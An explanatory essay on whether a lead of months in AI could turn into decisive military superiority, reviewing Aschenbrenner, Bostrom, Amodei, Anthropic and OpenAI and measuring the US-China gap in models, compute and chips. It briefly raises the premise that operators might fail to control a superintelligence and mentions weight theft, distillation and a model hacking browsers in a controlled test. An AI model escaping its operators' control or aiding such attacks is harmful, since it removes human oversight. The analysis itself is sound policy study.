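# Can a lead of months in AI become decisive military superiority?

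## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security, along with some heads of AI companies, argue that a small lead in AI could decide the military rivalry between the United States and China. On their account, the first country to build AI that can do the work of AI researchers will improve its systems so quickly that its rival cannot catch up. It will then use those systems to invent and build weapons, and within a few years no other military will be able to resist it. Estimates of the lead required range from a few months to several years.

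The best-known version of the claim comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner released on June 4, 2024. Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) had questioned its assumptions in print. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). He launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside the essays, so he had a financial stake in the future he described. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, gives the essays much of the credit for bringing the idea into AI policy, where it is now often an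 unstated assumption.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI, and it would lead from AGI to superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design an even better machine. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models.

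An AI lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's capabilities at one moment, measured in years of progress at the ordinary pace. At that pace, a six-month lead is a six-month gap. If both countries speed up to ten times that pace and the follower stays six months behind, the gap grows to five years. Most of the argument for decisive superiority depends on the gap widening in this way.

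A decisive military advantage is the ability to defeat a rival's forces, including its nuclear forces, with losses the winner is willing to accept. A country does not have this advantage if it could destroy its rival but would lose its own largest cities.

### Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage"

The usual term for this kind of superiority, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Bostrom's earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) described the world order that such an advantage would allow, with a single decision-making agency at the top. World domination is a more demanding standard than victory in a war. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it may require far more than the power to threaten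 destruction, perhaps including safety from any future attack.

Bostrom argued that the prospect depends on takeoff speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a fast takeoff, the first project would complete its takeoff before the second began. In a slow one, several projects would advance at the same time, and none would get far enough ahead to dictate terms to the others.

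A moderate takeoff might or might not give the leader a decisive advantage. In Bostrom's example, a project needs a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and starts that year six months ahead of its nearest competitor. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore has strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the point of self-improvement. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive advantage. The result depends heavily on his assumption that progress is slow at first and then sudden. If progress were spread evenly over the year, the follower would be halfway there when the leader finished.

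In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo used historical analogies to argue that even gradual progress might leave one project decisively ahead.

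Large language models changed the odds somewhat. Because they need long training runs, Pimpale expects the transition to strong superintelligence to take months to years at best, and thinks several projects will probably make it at the same time. Pimpale calls that pace slow, but it is moderate on Bostrom's scale, and Aschenbrenner's forecast falls in the same range.

### From automated researchers to dominance

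Aschenbrenner's argument starts with an estimate, in Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, of how many artificial researchers could run on the chips he expected to exist by 2027. He assumes tens of millions of AI chips at about a dollar an hour each, and uses the price of output from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, which was roughly 33,000 tokens (fragments of words) per dollar. That comes to about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, those chips could do the thinking of some 200 million people. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred then working at a leading lab.

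Aschenbrenner does not expect research to go a million times faster, because the new workforce would have to share a limited supply of compute for its experiments. He considers this the most important bottleneck. He guesses that automated researchers could still get at least ten times as much out of the same compute as people do, by catching bugs before a run, choosing experiments better and predicting more of the results. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. He bases this guess on conversations with colleagues and on the observation that some human researchers already achieve ten times what others do with equal compute. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among specialists on whether AI progress will speed up or level off as AI takes over more of the research, and warns that new data may not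 settle the matter.

Aschenbrenner makes the military case in a later chapter of Situational Awareness, "The Free World Must Prevail", which starts from the assumption that superintelligence has been achieved. He argues that a country behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but a country behind in superintelligence could not, because superintelligence would speed up every branch of military research at once. Billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, could develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. He illustrates this by speeding up the twentieth century, with a couple of years to go from horses and trenches to tank armies, a couple more to reach supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, and a couple more to reach stealth and precision weapons.

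The leader must also produce what it designs, so the argument next turns to production. Aschenbrenner expects an industrial explosion, very fast growth of production when robots and automated factories build more of themselves. Today a country that keeps adding factories runs short of workers, and robots that can do all the work would remove that limit. The leader could then make missile interceptors by the million and drones by the billion. He is vague about the rate. In this chapter he finds growth of tens of percent a year plausible, while in the earlier one he mentions 30 percent and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". An economy growing at 30 percent takes more than two and a half years to double once, so a country with a short lead would gain far less from that rate than from multiple doublings a year. He also allows that robotics might delay the explosion by a few years.

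He then extends the claim to nuclear powers. He thinks better sensors, tiny drones and mass-produced missile defences would probably let the leader eliminate a rival's nuclear deterrent.

Aschenbrenner concedes that "we don't know the limits of science and the many frictions" that could slow progress. He replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike inventions, only the kind of edge that advanced armies have had over backward ones before. This reply addresses the limits of science better than the frictions. A weapon well within the laws of physics may still take years to test, manufacture and deliver to trained units, and a leader only months ahead doesn't have those years.

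### Three years, two years, or months

Aschenbrenner makes three claims, which readers often treat as one, about how long a lead would be enough for decisive military superiority. All three concern a lead in reaching superintelligence, so an advantage in today's models counts only if it lasts until then.

The most cautious claim is that a lead of one to three years "could mean" an advantage as decisive as the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology. At a century of progress per decade, ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of two or three years becomes a gap of 20 or 30, which roughly matches his estimate. A one-year lead becomes a gap of only ten years, so it would need faster progress to be as decisive.

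A few paragraphs later he makes a stronger claim, that a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance". Two years is within the range he has just given, but the opponent is different. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the new claim concludes a passage about nuclear-armed rivals whose military power the leader could destroy "without taking significant casualties". He has become more confident about beating a much harder opponent, and between the two claims he offers a list of technologies that might be invented.

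"If there is a rapid intelligence explosion," he writes, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". A few months might then separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is substantially superhuman. The claim depends on that condition, and even then he calls it only plausible, because the reasoning that supports longer leads does not extend to a lead of months. If progress ran at ten times the ordinary pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a six-month lead would equal five. For six months to equal the 20 years of the Gulf War comparison, progress would have to run at forty times the ordinary pace, in weapons as well as in software.

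Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough by themselves for decisive military superiority, even before their owner has deployed them widely. In his account, they could shut down the rival's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms, or use engineered pathogens. None of this requires robot factories or a long series of advances in military technology. The claim about months therefore rests on separate evidence from the claims about years, and a reader could accept either without the other.

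Aschenbrenner considers the condition quite plausible. In Situational Awareness, he expects the move from fully automated AI research to vastly superhuman systems to take about a year, though he thinks it could take as little as a few months or as long as a few years. He also describes a slower path, in which AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, by 3 or more a year later, and by 10 or more only in 2028 or 2029. On that path, a country six months ahead when research is three times as fast would have a lead equal to about a year and a half of progress at the original pace.

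He does not always make the claim depend on how fast the intelligence explosion is. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, on the government programme he expects, he calls "a lead of months" "potentially decisive in military conflict" without mentioning the explosion's speed. Yet in the chapter that makes the military case, a two-month lead looks like a calamity for safety. In his account, the United States and China both race ahead without precautions and keep upsetting deterrence with new weapons, and if America does inch in front, its victory is probably pyrrhic. He wants a lead of about two years instead. The passages can be reconciled, since the side that is two months ahead might still prevail after terrible losses. But a military advantage is decisive, as defined above, only if the winner accepts the losses involved, and the two-month race he describes does not meet that standard.

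### The five conditions

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning from a wider set of texts, including statements by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It calls this reasoning the "dominance doctrine" and divides it into three steps. First, automated AI research turns even a small lead into one that nobody can close. Second, the leader uses its AI for novel weapons, cyberattacks and mass production, which give it a decisive strategic advantage. Third, it uses that advantage, by threat or by force, to stop every other AI programme for good. The paper aims to classify opinions and quotes Aschenbrenner at each step, so its close match with his essays confirms the structure of the argument but is little evidence of whether the argument is true.

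The claim also assumes that the operators of a superintelligence can keep it under control, a premise that discussions of national advantage tend to skip. If they cannot, the country that built it has no advantage to use, and it matters much less who was ahead. What follows assumes they can.

The three steps work only if someone has a lead worth having when the process starts and the rival lets the process run. With these two unstated assumptions included, the claim holds only if five things are true.

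1. A real lead exists and lasts. One country must be measurably ahead, and still ahead when AI becomes able to carry out AI research. Aschenbrenner himself doubted that this would happen by default. He thought China could build more power stations and data centres than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked, which the labs' security in 2024 made "trivial".

2. The lead widens quickly. A few months must grow into a capability gap of many years, which requires a fast takeoff and a follower who cannot simply copy each advance as it appears.

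3. The wider gap becomes usable military power in time. Between a design and a fighting force lies military adoption, the work of turning a technology into trained, supplied and organised forces. The leader has to complete enough of it before the follower has a superintelligence of its own with which to devise countermeasures.

4. That power overcomes the rival's deterrent. China and Russia both have nuclear weapons, and what protects such a state is its second-strike capability, nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. By Pimpale's analysis the attacker must defeat at least one of three things: the will or ability of the rival's leaders to order retaliation, the ability of the surviving forces to carry it out, or the power of the resulting damage to deter.

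5. The rival does not prevent it. A government that believes the argument has every reason to act before the gap opens, by theft, by sabotage of data centres, or by preventive attack, which means using force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" in the early period.

The claim holds only if all five conditions hold, which may be unlikely even if each one is likely. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the individual odds.

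The conditions also conflict with one another. A very fast takeoff supports the claim by widening the gap and giving the rival less time to notice and respond, but it also gives the leader less time to build anything before the follower goes through the same takeoff. Some of the new weapons could plausibly reach the forces during a lead of two or three years, but almost none would during a lead of three months, unless the decisive weapon needed no factory.

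## What have the leaders of AI companies said?

Among the heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written the most about AI leads and military power. He has discussed the subject in six essays since October 2024, and Anthropic published a policy paper on it in May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, published its own paper in February 2026 and left the question open. Most of these essays and papers are more cautious than Aschenbrenner's work. Where Amodei gives a figure for a crushing military lead, he puts it at three years.

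### A temporary lead that might last

Amodei first described his plan in "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), an essay mainly about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity. He recommended an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would need a clear advantage, though he thought even a temporary one might be enough. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until its adversaries preferred accepting the offer to facing a stronger enemy. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He gave no figure for the lead and warned that the plan would be very difficult to carry out. It relies heavily on bargaining, whereas Aschenbrenner relies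 mainly on new weapons.

Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and many people concluded that American limits on chip exports had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the limits now mattered more. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. The world would be bipolar, with such AI on both sides, if China could get that many chips, and unipolar for a time if it couldn't. He thought it unclear whether a unipolar world would last, but saw "at least the possibility" that the United States and its allies could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. In a footnote he added that he wanted to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance,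 not to deny them the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

The lead in this argument comes from one side having millions of chips and the other not having them. Amodei thought DeepSeek's model was close to American models seven to ten months older, but he didn't suggest that those months gave the United States any military edge. He also thought China might pull ahead if both sides had equal AI, because it had a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. Those advantages would presumably still matter if one side were a few months behind.

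Anthropic made the same case to Congress in December 2025. Testifying for the company, Chhabra (2025) told senators that the one point they should remember was access to advanced chips.

### A country of geniuses

In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) made a much starker military argument. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as we do. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one country's military owned it and other countries had nothing equivalent, he finds it hard to see how they could defend themselves, and he compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. His main example of a weapon is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones. AI would design them, speed up their manufacture and direct them in battle.

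Amodei answered two objections. The first is that other countries could develop countermeasures. He replied that only comparably powerful AI could produce them, so the outcome depends on the balance of power in AI. That balance might not hold, because each generation of AI can help design the next and the leader's advantage could keep growing. He thought AI might be only a year or two from building its successor by itself. The second objection is that nuclear weapons would protect a country from conquest. Amodei was "not totally sure" of that, since powerful AI might find submarines or disrupt the satellites that detect launches. He accepted that this might prove impossible, but thought the stakes too high to rely on that.

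Amodei wrote that nothing in the essay should be read as a claim of certainty or even likelihood. The comparison with mice also describes a country with powerful AI facing one without it. A follower six months behind would have what the leader had six months earlier, which may already be a "country of geniuses". A short lead would leave the follower helpless only if the runaway loop occurred, which Amodei presents as a risk.

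He also thought democracies could use a lead to build AI more carefully. Denying chips to autocracies could slow them, he thought, but it would give democracies at most a few years to "spend" this way before autocracies made their own chips. Democracies couldn't use the same time to get further ahead in weapons, and this conflict became sharper in his essays that autumn.

### OpenAI leaves the question open

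Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI and International Security* for OpenAI. They asked what national security officials would need to know about AI and which of those things AI companies could help to find out. They listed Aschenbrenner's argument as one view among several, and they think nobody yet has the technical knowledge to settle whether it is right.

Pruet and colleagues take the possibility seriously. In their example, if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one's first deployment, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Aschenbrenner uses the same tenfold rate. However, the example covers ten years and compares new sensors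 with old submarines, rather than one country with another. Pruet and colleagues don't estimate whether a six-month lead, equal to five years of progress at that rate, would be enough to find a rival's submarines.

They want to know, among other things, when AI will speed up militarily important science and whether a country with ten times its adversary's compute would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. On the first question, they found very few measurements and no sound way to project from them. Expert opinion offered little help. The head of Microsoft hoped to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned that AI could slow science down by getting good predictions out of wrong theories. A small lead could be decisive only if AI capabilities jump as resources increase, rather than rising gradually.

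The paper describes one specific way a small difference could have a large effect. Some military moves, such as reorganising supply lines, can look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. A slight advantage in planning would matter enormously if it let one side's AI look far enough ahead to detect such a trap when the other side's could not, and hardly at all otherwise. This argument is theoretical, and Pruet and colleagues give no evidence of how common such traps are between modern armed forces.

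They also thank eighteen people for interviews, most of them current or former officials and heads of research institutions. Nobody they spoke with was confident of predicting what would happen. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought the effect on the military would depend mainly on "the assimilation process" and compared the problem to sitting at a feast with your jaw wired shut. On that view, a country could lead in AI for months without its armed forces benefiting much.

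### From several months to three years

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the most specific numbers. The company put the American lead at several months or more but called such estimates uncertain. It thought the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs.

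Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound, because more chips allow more experiments, the experiments produce better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. It also claims that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". Danzig held the opposite view, but about the military as a whole, while Anthropic's examples are mostly software that could run on existing military equipment.

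Anthropic expects less from an American lead than Aschenbrenner does. It says an overwhelming lead would deter aggression, attract allies and give Washington leverage over Beijing. The company objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

In Anthropic's second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones in 2028. China adopts its slightly weaker models faster across its economy and armed forces, the balance of power shifts in its favour, and the democracies gain no security advantage from having developed the technology first. Anthropic wrote the scenario to argue for tighter controls, not as a forecast, but it shows that the company considers a lead of a few months too small to be decisive and thinks the follower could overcome it by adopting AI more quickly.

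In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei returned to his image of AI as a country of geniuses, this time with a population of 100 million. He suggested that ten million could work on military strategy, and ten million each on drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. If a nation with powerful AI faced one that had none or was three years behind, he wrote, it "could be" like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He again proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would also produce AI-powered drones and cyberdefences to protect its members.

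Amodei's comparison is about a lag of years, so citing it in support of a lead of months stretches it. It is extreme even for a lag of three years. Some five centuries separate medieval swordsmen from the Marines of 1944, so technology would have to advance at more than 150 times the ordinary pace to open that gap so quickly. At Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace, a three-year lead would be like the Marines of 1944 fighting soldiers of 1914, who had machine guns and heavy artillery. A six-month lead would be like the Marines fighting an army of 1939. Amodei doesn't say what pace he has in mind.

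### Slowing down while staying ahead

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that AI was improving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he reported that progress had accelerated drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This is some evidence for an intelligence explosion, but it isn't evidence that weapons research has accelerated too. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, and that democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

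*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's essay as arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei wrote that those projects would then be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wanted the US to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to act against smuggling. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

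Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In May, Anthropic had put the lead at several months or more, and a lead near the bottom of that range is shorter than the delay he had in mind. For the democracies to delay that long and stay ahead, they would first have to lengthen their lead, which is the purpose of the chip controls, or China would have to slow down as well.

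In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He supported coordinating with China on safety as long as the chip controls stayed in place. He also proposed a legal limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one, and Anthropic began with a 14-day wait of its own and a delay to its next training run. The rule would slow the process that is supposed to turn a short lead into a long one, so a country that adopted it alone would give up part of its lead with each new model.

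### The versions side by side

| Statement | Lead it assumes | Military result | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | One to three years, or months in a rapid intelligence explosion | Decisive superiority, even over a nuclear power | "Could" for one to three years, "would" for about two, "plausible" for months |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Clear but perhaps temporary | Superiority for a coalition of democracies | A very difficult aim |
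| Amodei, January 2025 | Millions of chips against far fewer | A commanding lead that might last | A possibility |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI against none | Other countries cannot defend themselves | A risk, with no claim of likelihood |
| Pruet and colleagues, February 2026 | None | Unknown | An open question |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Deterrence and leverage | A scenario |
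| Amodei, June 2026 | Three years, or powerful AI against none | Marines against swordsmen | "Could be" |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A Chinese lead, with no length given | China can dominate democracies | "Will be in a position to" |

Only Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of months might be enough for decisive military superiority. Amodei used his firmest wording in September 2026, in a passage where he doesn't specify the length of the lead.

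These companies have money at stake. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slower commercial race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. These interests are a reason to look for outside estimates of the facts the companies supply, such as the size of the lead, but they don't refute the companies' arguments.

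### Is the step to domination shown or asserted?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, published his objection the day after the September essay appeared. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that it needs enough military strength to deter an attack. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei argues that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies. Bauschard, borrowing a term from competitive debating, calls this argument "an incomplete link chain".

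He begins by asking what the lead is in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyberdefences, or AI at work in more of its factories. An American company could release the best model in September and lose first place to a Chinese one in October. He thinks the important question is what one side can do to the other. If China could attack American weapons through their software and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, that would be a serious advantage, regardless of how the two countries' models ranked. To turn a better model into drones, a country also has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to where the fighting is.

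In other essays, Amodei has considered who would do the work that Bauschard lists. In January he argued that AI could improve drones and speed up their manufacture, and that it could take over existing robots or build new ones. In June he assigned ten million geniuses to drone manufacture alone. But he doesn't estimate how long it would take to go from a design to a million delivered drones, and whether a lead of months is decisive depends on that figure more than on any other. Anthropic's "weeks, not years" comes closest to an estimate, but its examples are new abilities for existing forces.

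Amodei's reply is stronger on countermeasures, at least where the weaker side has no comparable AI, because that side would have to defend itself with human researchers against millions of artificial ones. The reply is much weaker for a rival a few months behind, which would also have millions of artificial researchers, only slightly less capable. Bauschard's objection is therefore strongest against the September passage, where any Chinese lead seems to be enough.

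Anthropic had already conceded much of this in May. It named model intelligence, domestic adoption, worldwide distribution and political stability as separate fronts of the competition. It ranked intelligence first but stated that "intelligence alone is not sufficient".

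## How long is the lead now, and what shortens it?

At the start of December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American model on general tests. On hacking tests, the gap was six to seven months in October. The United States had about seven times as much computing power as China, which is closer to a two-year lead. These figures differ because "the lead" can mean the models companies have released, the stronger ones they keep to themselves, the compute they can use, or the share of AI research that AI already does. Most of the measurements are of released models, while Aschenbrenner's argument is mainly about the other three.

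### Released models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights and the leading American ones mostly don't, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. It dates each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first equalled its score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By December 3, the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368.

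The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It grew by a day every day after that, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Raschka's method is also backward-looking. Strictly, the American lead is the time China will need to reach 368, which nobody can know until China gets there.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can finish. By Mozilla's figures, the task length that closed models can handle has doubled every 5.5 months, so a model 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could finish about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. A model 4.4 months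 behind it would do equally well on tasks of about seven hours. That advantage is useful, but much smaller than the one the coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

The gap in hacking matters more for military purposes, and it seems to be longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that gap from Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so October's higher figure doesn't show that the gap had widened again. A model six months behind can still be dangerous. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox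 browser for about $1,000 each, working out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

The measured lead can vary by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. This is probably because developers can practise for a public test, or train on its questions by accident. If that still holds, the gap on unfamiliar work is longer than the headline figures. Amodei's own estimate allows for this. He wrote that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", in a passage of his November essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

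### Unreleased models and automated research

Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. An American company that finishes a model in June and releases it in September looks three months less advanced than it is. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the error could go in either direction. The error has probably grown this autumn, because Anthropic has paused launches of new models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A Chinese company could now catch up on Raschka's chart while falling further behind Anthropic's unreleased models.

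An intelligence explosion would start with those internal models, because they do the AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see how much of the research at Anthropic or Moonshot is done by AI. A three-month lead in released models could therefore accompany a much longer lead in automated research, or no lead at all.

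### Computing power

Compute is easier to count from outside. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, and that new capacity doubles every nine months. A sevenfold gap is nearly three doublings, so at that rate China would need a little over two years to have what the United States has now. This rough conversion assumes that China's supply grows as fast as the world's, which American chip controls are meant to prevent.

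Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit. Epoch based this on satellite images, company disclosures, the efficiency of Huawei's chips and the site's cooling capacity, which indicates how much power the chips draw. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put Horinger at roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

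China's shortage of chips is much worse than its shortage of buildings and electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States.

If compute alone determined the quality of models, Chinese models would be about two years behind. They are less than one year behind, so Chinese companies must be making up much of the difference in other ways.

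### How a follower catches up

The fastest way to shorten the lead is to steal a model's weights. A thief who copies them has the finished model without paying to train it, which eliminates the lead that model provided. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and has to train the next one or steal again.

Stealing research ideas takes longer to help a rival than stealing model weights, but the benefit lasts longer. An employee can memorize a more efficient training method and take it to a rival, where it improves every model trained afterwards. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that such secrets mattered even more than weights in 2024. He predicted that, without much better security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, or by about the middle of 2026.

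It is hard to tell whether such theft has happened, because successful spies keep it secret. A Chinese company with the best American weights could match the best American model immediately, so the lag of several months between public models is some evidence that no company has them. That evidence is weak, because a company might hide the stolen model or lack the chips to offer it to customers. The lag is not evidence against the theft of ideas, which could be one reason the lag is so short.

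Aschenbrenner's complaint about security has held up better than his prediction. More than two years after he made the complaint, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's next generation of models would need a higher standard of security than the company had.

Distillation lets a company learn from a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems. The company sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work of discovering how to produce good ones. Distillation requires access to the rival's model and usually produces a somewhat worse one, so it helps a follower stay close behind but not overtake. American companies therefore protect their lead when they keep their best models to themselves.

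RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind as a result. The public figures don't show this yet. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind.

Companies can legally shorten a lead by studying published papers and open weights. These are available to everyone, so American companies can study Kimi as easily as Chinese companies can study American releases. At present the Americans probably gain more from open weights, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi. But publication leaves a lot out. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full recipe for the training data.

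### Chips made in China and chips rented abroad

In 2024 Aschenbrenner also warned that American chip controls might not hold China back for long. Chinese factories had shown they could make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough. He thought Huawei's best AI chip offered only two to three times less performance for the price than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He was unsure how many China could make, but saw a reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years.

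Huawei's main problem has been production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and consider it unlikely to catch up by 2030. One constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, though Epoch AI expects China's own production to ease it by 2028. By then, Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from nearly three times in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. So far, Aschenbrenner's warning about Chinese chips looks exaggerated.

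Chinese companies prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI. They don't need to import the chips, because they can rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this remote supply at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 (about twelve Horingers) and 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (about thirty-five). Renting must be partly why Chinese models are better than China's own stock of chips would suggest.

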